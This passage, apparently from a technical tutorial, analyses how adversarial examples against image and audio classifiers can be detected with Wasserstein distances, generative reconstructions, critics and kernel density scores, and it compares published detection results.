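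The attacks took one large step towards a chosen wrong digit and did not account for the detector. With the same threshold for all ten generators, the detector caught 96.7% of the images wrongly labelled 0 and every image wrongly labelled as another digit. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 4.4%. The samples were small, with 90 clean and 90 attacked images per generator.

The term $\lambda\|z\|^2$ keeps the code close to the values used to train the generator. Yi and colleagues added it because a powerful generator can imitate a digit of another class if the search can use any code. In their example, removing the term lowered the error of the 9 generator on an attacked 0 from 0.98 to 0.53. But the error on a clean 9 fell by a larger factor, from 0.08 to 0.01, so the two images were still easy to tell apart.

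They also tried a test that needs less computation because it involves no search. A network for each digit takes 95% of the pixels as input and predicts the square in the middle. The test caught 96% of attacks for images labelled 1, with a false positive rate of 2%, but only 76% for images labelled 2, with a false positive rate of 17%.

### A GAN conditioned on the predicted class

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, use a single GAN whose generator takes a class label as well as a code. Its discriminator, the network that competes with the generator, has two outputs: the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real and the probability $p_D(c \mid x)$ that it belongs to class $c$. If the classifier under attack predicts $\hat c$, the detector has three statistics:

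$$D(x), \qquad p_D(\hat c \mid x), \qquad \min_z \|x - G(z \mid \hat c)\|^2.$$

Only the third is a Wasserstein distance, in the sense explained above. The training loss is that of an ordinary GAN.

Wang and colleagues tested the generator's statistic alone, the sum of the logarithms of the discriminator's two probabilities, and a combination of all three statistics. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over this range, which is 10% for random guessing:

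| Score | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, one-step | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-10, one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 76% | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| Discriminator | 96% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| All three statistics | 96% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Mahalanobis | 93% | 95% | 52% | 89% |
| f-AnoGAN (no class labels) | 49% | 44% | 29% | 28% |

The Carlini–Wagner columns are for a version of the attack that makes the classifier at least 90% sure of the wrong class.

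On CIFAR-10, the generator's statistic was no better than guessing, and combining it with the discriminator's statistic made detection worse. The generator reproduced even clean photographs badly, so a small perturbation made no visible difference to the reconstruction error.

Wang and colleagues also trained a network that reconstructs an image from a noisy copy of it, instead of searching for a code. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, its mean squared error was about a tenth of that from a search. They used the network to recover the correct labels of detected images but did not test it as a detector. Because it receives the whole image, it might also copy the perturbation.

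Much of the discriminator's success probably comes from the class probability, which is in effect a second classifier's prediction, since the attacks had fooled only the first classifier. Wang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the discriminator together, at a false positive rate of 14%. This took larger perturbations than fooling the classifier alone, but with no limit on their size, every image they tried fooled both.

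### DiffDefense

*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) also searches for a code, but its generator is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise, runs the denoising process to get an image, and measures the squared difference between that image and the input. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting noise to reduce this difference. Five gradient steps were enough to repair most attacked images, and the remaining error can serve as a detection score.

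The AUROC was between 99% and 100% for five attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The tests used MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters. Several of the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible on a black background and allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 8.4. A model trained only on clean characters can hardly reproduce such perturbations.

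The range of 99% to 100% excludes DeepFool and Elastic Net, two attacks that search for small changes. Reconstruction in *DiffDefense* raised accuracy on DeepFool's MNIST images from 1% to 98%. But the reconstruction error can still be small, because removing a small perturbation adds little to the distance between the input and its reconstruction.

The score is again an upper bound on the distance to the nearest output, and with so few steps the search may end well before reaching that output. Silva and colleagues compare errors after an equal number of steps, so the score partly measures how quickly the search reduces the error. Their attacks targeted the classifier, not the reconstruction error.

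### Generators that reconstruct too little or too much

A detector raises false alarms on the kinds of ordinary input that its generator cannot produce. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018) shows an extreme case with points in seven clusters. An ordinary GAN ended up producing points from only one cluster, so a detector based on it would have flagged points from the other six. A GAN trained with the Wasserstein distance covered all seven, but it also produced some points between the clusters, so a detector based on it would wrongly accept inputs there.

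Autoencoders often reconstruct unusual images well, because they can learn to restore images without learning which ones are common. Tong, Wolf and Krishnaswamy (2019), in *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators*, gave an all-black image to autoencoders trained on handwritten digits. The image contains no digit, but it is close to the average image and easy to restore. A standard convolutional autoencoder rated only about 7% of real digits as less suspicious than the black image.

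Contaminated training data makes this worse, because the autoencoder learns to restore the anomalies too. Tong and colleagues trained on one digit and used the other nine as anomalies. The convolutional autoencoder's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 83.2% when other digits made up 10% of the training set.

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to address this problem in a search for unusual particle collisions. The distance is measured between the training data and samples from the distribution that the autoencoder has learned. In one training run, it rose sharply when the model collapsed, just as the AUROC fell, so it can reveal the failure without examples of anomalies. The distance compares the distributions as a whole, and the score for a single input is still its reconstruction error.

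### Comparing the model's responses

Several recent detectors also generate a second version of the input, but they compare a model's responses to the two versions. A small perturbation to the pixels or sound samples can change the response a lot, so comparing responses avoids the limit on how much the reconstruction error can rise.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) protects a system that recognises faked speech. A diffusion model adds a little noise to the recording and then removes it. A genuine recording should keep nearly the same score, while the score of a fake that an attacker has disguised as genuine should move back towards fake. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) applies the same test to a system that recognises speakers, and sets the threshold from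 clean recordings alone. If a perturbation survives the denoising, the score may hardly change, and the attack then goes undetected.

*MirrorCheck* (2024) detects attacks on models that describe images. It passes the model's caption to an image generator and compares the features of the generated picture with those of the input. If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a truck, the generated picture shows a truck, and its features differ from those of the input.

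Yi and colleagues had tried this idea on speech in 2019. They turned each transcript back into sound and correlated it with the recording. The correlation was close to zero for all ten attacked recordings, but it was also low for some clean recordings whose transcripts contained errors. The same synthetic voice produced both the original sentences and the reconstructions, which favoured the method.

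*FlowPure* (2025) trains a model that moves attacked images gradually towards clean ones, and scores an input by the squared speed at which it starts to move. This doesn't require producing a purified version of the input. If the movement were straight and steady over one unit of time, the score would equal the squared distance from the input to its purified version. The detection results are preliminary.

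None of these scores is the Wasserstein distance from the input to a set of generated samples.

### Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality

A critic makes it possible to estimate the order-1 Wasserstein distance without finding a transport plan. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality,

$$W_1(P, Q) = \sup_{f} \big(\mathbb{E}_{X \sim P} f(X) - \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q} f(Y)\big),$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions with slope at most 1, meaning that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le \|x - y\|$ for every pair of points. Mathematicians call such functions 1-Lipschitz.

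The easier half of the proof shows that the difference in averages is at most the smallest average distance $\|X - Y\|$ over all couplings of $P$ and $Q$. For any coupling, the difference is the average of $f(X) - f(Y)$, which cannot exceed the average of $\|X - Y\|$. The harder half shows that the best function reaches this bound.

In the earlier example with mass at positions 0, 1 and 10, the function $f(x) = x$ is enough to compute the order-1 distances. The average position is 1.1 for the reference distribution, 1.4 for the near shift and 4.1 for the far shift. The shifted averages differ from the reference average by 0.3 and 3, which are the order-1 distances.

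A Wasserstein GAN uses a neural network, called the critic, as $f$. The critic trains to make the difference between its average outputs on real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator trains to reduce that difference. To limit the critic's slope, early versions kept every weight between −0.01 and 0.01. Later versions add a penalty when the length of the critic's gradient differs from 1 at points between real and generated images. If the slope can reach $K$, the critic estimates up to $K$ times the Wasserstein distance.

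### What a critic measures for one input

Suppose a critic with slope at most 1 gives high values to ordinary samples, which follow $Q$. Its score gap for an input $x$ is the average value of the samples minus the value of $x$. The bound on the slope applies to each sample, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q} f(Y) - f(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\|x - Y\| = W_1(\delta_x, Q).$$

The gap is therefore at most the average distance from the input to the samples. The critic $f(y) = \|x - y\|$ would reach this bound, but it is specific to the input $x$, and a detector has to use the same critic for every input. With samples at 0, 1 and 5 and the critic $f(y) = -y$, an input at 4 has a gap of 2, while its average distance to the samples is 2.67. An input at 0 has a gap of −2, so it looks more ordinary than the average sample.

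A critic can still detect small perturbations much better than the average distance can, but which ones it detects depends on the data it was trained against. For the long, thin cloud and an attack that adds $(0, 1)$, the best critic is $f(x) = -x_2$. It ranks inputs exactly as the difference between the squared distances to ordinary and attacked samples does, so it detects this attack equally well and also misses an attack that adds $(0, -1)$. If half of the training attacks add $(0, 1)$ and half add $(0, -1)$, the best critic is $-|x_2|$, which detects both.

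In a GAN, those data come from the generator, and successful training makes their distribution match that of the real data. $\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f$ is then zero for every $f$. A constant function is therefore as good a critic as any other, so the objective doesn't determine the critic's values on other inputs.

Haloui and colleagues describe the same problem for the discriminator of an ordinary GAN. With real density $p_r$ and generated density $p_g$, its best possible output is

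$$D(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x) + p_g(x)},$$

which is 1/2 wherever the densities agree. This output ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio between real and generated data. It would suit an attack detector if the generator produced attacks, but a GAN's generator trains to produce ordinary images.

### A Wasserstein GAN as an anomaly detector

Haloui and colleagues used a trained critic directly to detect anomalies. For the seven clusters, they treated any point as anomalous if the critic's value was outside the range for the training data, and the results looked promising. They then trained a Wasserstein GAN on the digits 1 to 9 and gave its critic images of 0, but the values for the zeros overlapped with those for the other digits.

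They then discarded the critic and used the generator. After GAN training, they trained an encoder $E$ to minimise $\|x - G(E(x))\|^2$ on ordinary digits, and used this reconstruction error as the score. A model trained without 4s tended to reconstruct a 4 as a 9, which gives the large error needed to detect it.

They repeated the test with each digit as the anomaly and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The area averaged 77%, ranging from 97% for the digit 0 to 51% for the digit 1. About 36% of the test images were anomalies, so a random score would achieve roughly the same figure. Published results for two earlier methods averaged 54% (BiGAN, another GAN with an encoder) and 33% (a variational autoencoder).

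The generator was trained using the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data, but the score is an upper bound on the squared distance from an input to the generator's nearest output. The encoder could be added to any GAN. None of the anomalies were adversarial inputs.

### Training a critic against corrupted data

Tong and colleagues keep the critic but replace the generator with a corrupted copy of the ordinary data, which never comes to resemble the original. Their Lipschitz anomaly discriminator learns to separate the two. For images, they make the copy by cutting each picture into patches of 4 × 4 pixels and shuffling them. The average gap between the critic's scores for the ordinary and the corrupted data estimates the Wasserstein distance between them, as long as the gradient penalty keeps the critic's slope close to 1. For one input, the gap is only a lower bound on the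 average distance.

The best critic provably flags corrupted points that are far enough from the ordinary data. Let $C$ be its highest value on ordinary data. Along each path of the cheapest transport plan, the critic falls at its maximum slope of 1, so a corrupted point at distance $d$ from the nearest ordinary point has a value of at most $C - d$. Ordinary points have values of at least $C - R$, where $R$ is the largest distance between two of them. If $d$ is greater than $R$, the corrupted point has a lower value than every ordinary input, which marks it as more suspicious.

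For CIFAR-10, $R$ is at least about 20, the typical distance between two photographs, so a perturbation of length 1.74 is far too short for the guarantee to apply.

Contaminated training data harms this method less. If a share $\gamma$ of the training data consists of anomalies, and the corruption matches those anomalies exactly, the contamination only multiplies the critic's objective by $1 - \gamma$, so the best critic stays the same. Shuffled patches don't match other digits exactly, but the AUROC on MNIST fell only from 94.0% to 90.1% at 10% contamination. The critic also ranked the all-black image as more suspicious than every real digit.

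With clean training data, the convolutional autoencoder did better than the critic on MNIST, and combining the two gave an AUROC of 98.1%. On CIFAR-10, with one class treated as ordinary and the others as anomalies, the average AUROC was 56.5% for the critic, 60.4% for the autoencoder and 63.5% for the combination. When birds were the ordinary class, the critic scored 41.1%, which is worse than chance. Tong and colleagues did not test the critic on adversarial inputs, and an adversarial perturbation changes an image far less than shuffling its patches does.

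## How entropic regularisation connects the two scores

The same formula gives either the average distance from an input to a set of samples or a density estimated from those samples, depending on one parameter. This parameter controls how strongly the transport plan may favour the samples closest to the input.

With a single input $x$ and samples $y_1, \ldots, y_N$, the plan has no freedom as long as every sample must receive $1/N$ of the mass. Suppose instead that the plan may choose the share $p_i$ that goes to $y_i$, but pays a penalty for departing from equal shares. Let $c_i$ be the cost of moving all the mass from $x$ to $y_i$. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the chosen shares from equal ones, so the score is

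$$S_\lambda(x) = \min_{p}\Big(\sum_i p_i c_i + \lambda \sum_i p_i \log (N p_i)\Big).$$

This kind of penalty, which spreads the plan over many samples, is called entropic regularisation. It also makes a good plan between two large distributions much faster to find.

The minimum has a closed form. Let

$$Z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{-c_i/\lambda}, \qquad p_i^* = \frac{e^{-c_i/\lambda}}{N Z}.$$

Substituting these into the bracket turns it into $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*) - \lambda \log Z$. The divergence is zero when $p = p^*$ and positive otherwise, so the best shares are $p_i^*$ and the score is

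$$S_\lambda(x) = -\lambda \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} e^{-c_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

Now let the cost be half the squared distance, $c_i = \tfrac12\|x-y_i\|^2$. Each term in the sum is then a Gaussian bump centred on a sample, with variance $\lambda$ in every direction. Averaging such bumps is a standard way to estimate a density from samples, known as a Gaussian kernel density estimate. In $d$ dimensions, the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

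$$-\log \hat p(x) = \frac{S_\lambda(x)}{\lambda} + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\lambda).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the transport score and the likelihood score of the kernel density estimate therefore rank all inputs identically.

### From the average distance to the nearest sample

When $\lambda$ is large, unequal shares are expensive, and the score approaches the average cost. With half the squared distance, that is half the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance. When $\lambda$ is small, the plan sends nearly everything to the nearest sample, and the score approaches the cost of reaching it. For samples at 0, 1 and 5 and an input at 4, the costs are 8, 4.5 and 0.5:

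| $\lambda$ | Share sent to 0 | Share sent to 1 | Share sent to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32% | 33% | 35% | 4.29 |
| 10 | 22% | 31% | 47% | 3.87 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.1% | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

The score always lies between the lowest cost, 0.5, and the average cost, 4.33. It exceeds the lowest cost by at most $\lambda \log N$, the penalty for sending all the mass to one sample. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and $\lambda = 0.01$, this bound is only 0.11, so a narrow kernel density estimate on pixels is practically a nearest-neighbour score.

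Lowering $\lambda$ repairs the failure on the circle, where the average distance made the empty centre look more ordinary than the data. The centre is at distance 1 from every sample, so it scores 0.5 whatever the shares. A point on the circle can favour its neighbours:

| $\lambda$ | Centre | Point on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
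| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The order reverses near $\lambda = 0.37$, where each bump has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Wider bumps overlap in the middle of the circle and fill the hole.

The long, thin cloud behaves similarly. With unlimited samples, the kernel estimate is the original Gaussian with $\lambda$ added to both variances, which makes them $100 + \lambda$ and $0.01 + \lambda$. At $\lambda = 100$, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.5 for the ordinary input $(10, 0)$ but only 0.01 for $(0, 1)$, which lies far off the cloud. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the distances are 1 and 50, so the ordinary input correctly gets the lower score. The two distances are equal at $\lambda = 1$.

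Even with a small $\lambda$, the score is not sensitive to every small perturbation. The gradient of $S_\lambda$ at $x$ is $x$ minus the weighted mean of the samples, and its length is at most $\sqrt{2S_\lambda(x)}$. The slope of $\sqrt{2S_\lambda}$ is therefore at most 1 for every $\lambda$, so the bound of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 perturbations applies here too. Unlike points in the thin cloud, photographs have no close neighbours among 50,000 others, so a kernel density estimate on pixels should also detect small attacks poorly.

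Glow reacted so strongly to the altered frog because its density can be much steeper in some directions than in others and is not a sum of round bumps. The formula therefore connects the Wasserstein distance to one particular density estimate, but doesn't make the distance equivalent to the likelihood of a deep model.

### Transport as maximum likelihood

Rigollet and Weed (2018), in *Entropic optimal transport is maximum-likelihood deconvolution*, proved a related result about fitting a distribution to data. Deconvolution means recovering the distribution $P$ of some quantity from measurements of it that contain noise. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$. Maximum likelihood picks the $P$ that makes the measurements most probable. The theorem states that the same $P$ minimises

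$$\min_{(X,Y)} \Big(\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 + \sigma^2 I(X;Y)\Big),$$

where $X$ follows $P$, $Y$ follows the measurements, and $I$ is their mutual information, which is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The noise variance has the role of $\lambda$.

The theorem requires that if the family of candidates contains $P$, it also contains every distribution that puts mass only where $P$ does. The set of all distributions on at most $k$ points meets this condition. With $\sigma = 0$, fitting such a distribution is $k$-means clustering, which assigns each measurement to one centre. The entropic version divides each measurement between several centres. Rigollet and Weed point out that for data from a mixture of Gaussians, maximum likelihood converges to the true centres as data accumulate, but $k$-means does not.

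When the family of candidates is too small, the two criteria can rank them differently. Rigollet and Weed consider two candidates, with noise of standard deviation 1. One puts half its mass at 0 and half at 4, and the other puts half at 2 and half at 6. Suppose the only measurement is 2. The average half squared distance is 2 for the first candidate and 4 for the second, so the first is better by the transport criterion. But the measurement is about 3.7 times as likely under the second, which has a point exactly at 2. Adding the mutual information doesn't change either result, because with a single measurement there is again only one possible plan for each candidate.

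This is the same problem as with the circle, but in one dimension, where 2 is the empty centre of the first candidate. The remedy is also to let the plan change the candidate's weights, with a penalty for the divergence. Transport and likelihood then agree for every family. Because a detector keeps the reference distribution fixed and varies the input, it needs this relaxed version.

The squared distance is specific to Gaussian noise. For noise with density $f$, the matching ground cost is $-\log f(x-y)$. The plain distance, an order-1 cost, corresponds to noise with density proportional to $e^{-\|x-y\|/\lambda}$, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

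Vayer and Lasalle (2025), in *A note on the relations between mixture models, maximum-likelihood and entropic optimal transport*, carry the relation over to mixtures, in what they describe as a teaching note on a known result. A mixture has $K$ components with weights $\pi_j$ and densities $p(x \mid j)$. The cost of assigning $x$ to component $j$ is $-\log p(x \mid j)$, and

$$-\log p(x) = \min_{p}\Big(\sum_j p_j\big(-\log p(x\mid j)\big) + \sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\pi_j}\Big).$$

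A kernel density estimate is a mixture with one round component per sample. If the mixture is instead a single Gaussian with the covariance of the data, there are no shares to choose, so the transport cost is already the likelihood score. A mixture can also have a few stretched components, and unlike with round ones, its density can then fall steeply in the directions in which the data hardly vary.

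The best shares are the probabilities that $x$ came from each component. The expectation–maximisation algorithm computes these probabilities in the first half of every step, then keeps them fixed while it updates the components in the second half. Vayer and Lasalle show that both halves lower the same regularised transport cost.

### A likelihood for a GAN

A GAN gives no usable density for a real photograph, which almost never matches one of its outputs exactly. Balaji, Hassani and colleagues (2019), in *Entropic GANs meet VAEs*, supply a density by assuming that every image is a generator output plus noise:

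$$p(x \mid z) = C\,e^{-\ell(x, G(z))/\lambda}.$$

Here $z$ is a code drawn from a standard Gaussian, $\ell$ is the ground cost and $C$ is a constant. If the cost is half the squared distance, the noise is Gaussian with variance $\lambda$. The density of an image is the average of $p(x \mid z)$ over all codes, so it is a kernel density estimate built from infinitely many generated samples.

In principle, a defender could compute it by drawing codes and averaging. But few of the draws would look anything like the input, so the estimate would be very noisy. Balaji and colleagues instead use a distribution $q$ over the codes that match the input, and bound the log-likelihood from below:

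$$\log p(x) \ge -\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathbb{E}_q\,\ell(x, G(z)) + \mathrm{H}(q) - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_q\|z\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The first term penalises the distance from the input to the matching outputs. The second is the entropy of $q$, often called the coupling entropy, which raises the likelihood when a wide range of codes can produce something close to the input. The third is the latent likelihood, which is low when only unusual codes can do so.

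For example, suppose a generator maps a one-dimensional code $z$ to $3z$, and the noise variance is 1. Inputs then follow a Gaussian with variance 10. For the input 6, the best $q$ is a Gaussian with mean 1.8 and variance 0.1. The three terms are −0.63, 0.27 and −1.67, and adding them to the constant, −1.84, gives −3.87, the exact log-density.

The bound is exact only if $q$ gives the true probabilities of the codes given the input. Otherwise it falls short by the divergence of $q$ from those probabilities. In the example, moving the mean of $q$ from 1.8 to 2 lowers the bound by 0.2.

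Balaji and colleagues obtain $q$ from a Wasserstein GAN trained with entropic regularisation. It has two critics, $D_1$ for real images and $D_2$ for generated ones, and $q(z)$ is proportional to

$$p(z)\exp\Big(\frac{D_1(x) - D_2(G(z)) - \ell(x,G(z))}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Without $D_2$, this would be the exact distribution of the codes given the input. $D_2$ appears because the training plan must use every generated image exactly as often as the generator produces it. The gap in the bound thus comes from fixing the weights, as in Rigollet and Weed's example.

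On data from a known linear model, the average gap was 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.06 in ten, where the log-likelihood itself averaged about −46. Nonlinear generators did worse on Gaussian data:

| Dimensions | Exact log-likelihood | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −16.4 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| 10 | −35.2 | −43.6 | 8.5 |
| 20 | −58.0 | −66.6 | 8.5 |
| 30 | −91.8 | −100.7 | 8.9 |
| 64 | −203.5 | −217.5 | 14.1 |

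A gap that was the same for every input would not affect detection. But variation of 14.1 nats (about 20 bits) could hide an attack, because that is as much as a model needs to assign a label 99.999% probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 48 times as many dimensions as the largest case.

Balaji and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten 1s and scored 1,000 images from each of several sets. The 1s scored highest, most other digits scored clearly lower, and SVHN's house numbers scored lower still. Within SVHN, the images that resembled handwritten digits scored highest.

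For ordinary GANs, which provide no $q$, they suggest drawing several codes and keeping the one whose output is closest to the input. With squared distances and the entropy left out, the negative of the bound is then proportional to

$$\|x - G(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|^2,$$

plus a constant. This is the same expression that Yi and colleagues minimised to find a code for each digit. The reconstruction error is its first term, and their penalty on unusual codes is the latent likelihood.

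With this shortcut, a GAN trained on CIFAR-10 gave lower values to photographs of office objects than to CIFAR-10 images, and even lower values to handwritten digits. Balaji and colleagues did not test that GAN on SVHN, the best-known case of the likelihood paradox. They left outlier detection to future work, and none of their test images were adversarial.

### One architecture, two training goals

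The noise in this model matters because a generator can do well on the Wasserstein distance and still have a useless density. Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed this in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs* (2017). They trained the same normalizing flow architecture on small photographs of faces, once by maximum likelihood and once as the generator of a Wasserstein GAN.

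| | Maximum likelihood | Wasserstein GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per dimension, new real faces | 4.27 | Above 8 |
| Bits per dimension, the model's own samples | 4.35 | −1.12 |
| Appearance of samples | Less coherent faces | More coherent faces |

A score above 8 means that the GAN-trained flow fit real faces worse than a model that had learned nothing. Its own samples had a negative score, which is possible because a density can exceed 1. The difference of more than 9 bits per value is about 28,000 bits per image.

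All 19,867 validation images had low densities, so the poor average did not come from a few outliers. Danihelka and colleagues conclude that the flow had concentrated its samples on a surface with almost no volume. Real faces lie near that surface but not on it. The Wasserstein distance measures only the short move to the surface, whereas the likelihood score can become enormous.

They also trained a separate critic to estimate the distance between generated and real faces. Among three flows of different depths trained by maximum likelihood, the critic ranked the deepest as closest to the real data, as the densities did. The disagreement therefore depends on the training objective. Maximum likelihood had spread the flows' probability mass over a region that covered the real faces, where both measures are meaningful.

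Adding noise reconciles the two measures. Take any transport plan between $P$ and $Q$ and add Gaussian noise of variance $\lambda$ to both ends of every move. The divergence between two such Gaussians is their squared distance divided by $2\lambda$, and mixing them cannot increase the average divergence. With $P_\lambda$ and $Q_\lambda$ for the noisy distributions, this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\lambda \,\|\, Q_\lambda) \le \frac{W_2^2(P,Q)}{2\lambda}.$$

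Two parallel line segments 0.001 apart have an infinite divergence. Adding noise of variance 0.01 reduces it to at most 0.00005. But noise that hides the generator's small errors can also hide an attacker's small changes.

### Comparisons on the same adversarial inputs

No published study appears to compare the two scores on the same adversarial inputs with the same features and reference samples. Nwaigwe and colleagues compared their Wasserstein ratio with random subspace analysis, which does not use a density. Two other studies come closer to a controlled comparison.

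Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*, an earlier version of the BATER paper, compared its Wasserstein distances with a kernel density detector on the classifier's last hidden layer. As *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) describes that detector, it fits one kernel density estimate per class and passes the densities to a logistic regression. The detection rates below are for a false positive rate of 5%:

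| Dataset | Attack | AUROC, kernel density | AUROC, BATER | Detection, kernel density | Detection, BATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 94.5% | 98.0% | 46.4% | 88.1% |
| | One-step | 87.3% | 99.5% | 40.1% | 99.1% |
| | PGD | 79.1% | 97.1% | 14.8% | 88.1% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 93.2% | 99.9% | 61.6% | 99.7% |
| | One-step | 93.3% | 99.9% | 69.2% | 99.8% |
| | PGD | 80.1% | 98.9% | 27.5% | 95.7% |
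| ImageNet subset | Carlini–Wagner | 81.1% | 94.1% | 45.2% | 53.8% |
| | One-step | 91.4% | 98.9% | 72.7% | 98.9% |
| | PGD | 98.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 90.4% |

BATER wins eight of the nine comparisons, but its random weights seem to account for much of the lead. When Li and colleagues ran its Wasserstein scheme on an ordinary network against PGD, the AUROC averaged over classes was 54% on CIFAR-10, far below the kernel density detector's 79.1%. The drop on the ImageNet subset was even larger. On MNIST the average was 91%, above the kernel density detector's 80.1%. Class averages are not strictly comparable with AUROCs for a whole dataset.

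The other study works with pixels. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, scored 1,024 clean and 1,024 attacked CIFAR-10 images with several detectors. They included three corrected likelihoods from Glow and the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, which is an upper bound on the distance to its nearest output. The PGD attacks changed each value by at most 2 or 8 brightness levels. The AUROCs were:

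| Score | PGD, 2 levels | PGD, 8 levels | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 41.8% | 73.2% | 47.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 59.1% | 76.1% | 52.3% |
| Likelihood corrected for file size | 60.7% | 98.8% | 51.3% |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 50.7% | 61.8% | 50.0% |
| Glow inversion error | 91.7% | 94.6% | 96.1% |

All three likelihood scores detected the larger PGD attack better than the autoencoder's reconstruction error did, as we would expect from the limited slope of pixel distances. All four scores were close to chance against Carlini–Wagner. The comparison did not include plain likelihood.

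The inversion error in the last row is the difference between an image and its reconstruction after passing through Glow and back. It would be zero in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors grow where the inverse map is steep. Osada and colleagues expect this steepness just outside the region of ordinary images. Their paper calls the score reconstruction error, but it is neither a density nor a transport distance. None of the attacks in the table were designed to evade the detectors.

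A defender could test the two scores directly by fixing the features and the reference samples, computing $S_\lambda$ for each attacked and clean input, and varying only $\lambda$. The largest values of $\lambda$ would give the Wasserstein score and smaller ones the kernel density scores, so any difference in AUROC would come only from the choice of score.

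## Testing batches and streams of inputs

A detector that receives a batch of inputs can compare the batch's distribution with that of ordinary inputs. This can reveal a change in spread or shape even if each input looks ordinary on its own.

Suppose ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One attacker sends a large batch with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. Another sends a batch in which half the inputs are −1 and half are 1. Values like those in both batches are common among ordinary inputs.

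| Batch | Average likelihood score | Average order-1 distance of single inputs | Order-1 distance of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.42 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Half −1, half 1 | 1.42 | 1.17 | 0.54 |

Both averages of single-input scores make the narrow batch look safer than an ordinary one, and they are almost the same for the batch of −1s and 1s as for an ordinary batch. The batch distance is well above zero for both of these batches. Averaging single-input distances amounts to using a transport plan that spreads each input's mass over all the reference samples. The plan for the batch distance can instead send each input to a nearby reference sample, so the distance between two identical distributions is zero.

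A typicality test flags a batch if its average likelihood score is unusually high or low. It would catch the narrow batch but miss the batch of −1s and 1s, whose average score is exactly that of ordinary inputs.

The values in the table are for an unlimited number of inputs. A batch of 100 ordinary inputs is typically about 0.13 from the reference distribution by chance, so the threshold has to allow for that.

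Even with batches, the Wasserstein distance is weak at detecting small steps in directions that hardly vary. In the long, thin cloud, an attack that adds $(0, 1)$ to every input moves the distribution by 1. But the average of 100 ordinary inputs typically differs from the true mean by about 1 along the cloud, so an ordinary batch can score as high as an attacked one. The Wasserstein distance needs thousands of inputs to detect this attack reliably, whereas the likelihood score detects it from single inputs.

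### When batches are realistic

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that keeps a queue of recent queries and tests each full window. After an alarm, the service can slow down the sender, switch on a defence that needs more computation, or ask a person to check the queries. The same kind of test can screen training data from third parties, where someone may have manipulated whole batches. The frames of a video also form a natural batch. In a small test on 65 clips of 40 frames each, the paper's detector caught 81.5% of the altered clips and raised no false alarms.

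Testing many inputs together suits sensors even better, since they produce a stream of readings from one machine and an attacker usually has to falsify many in a row. It is less suited to a public website, where an attacker may need only one successful upload and can hide it among other people's.

Hiding works because ordinary inputs dilute the signal. Let a share $\eta$ of the batch follow the attack distribution $A$ and the rest follow the ordinary distribution $P$. Then

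$$W_1\big((1-\eta)P + \eta A,\; P\big) = \eta\, W_1(A, P).$$

When a fraction $\eta$ of a batch is attacked, the batch's Wasserstein distance from ordinary inputs is $\eta$ times that of the attacked inputs alone. This follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, because the dilution multiplies every critic's score gap by $\eta$. If the attacked inputs alone are at distance 2, a batch containing 5% of them is at distance 0.1, which is less than the 0.13 that 100 ordinary inputs reach by chance. For one-dimensional inputs, the chance distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so if an attacker halves the attacked share, the defender needs about four times as many inputs.

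### How far a batch must be from ordinary data

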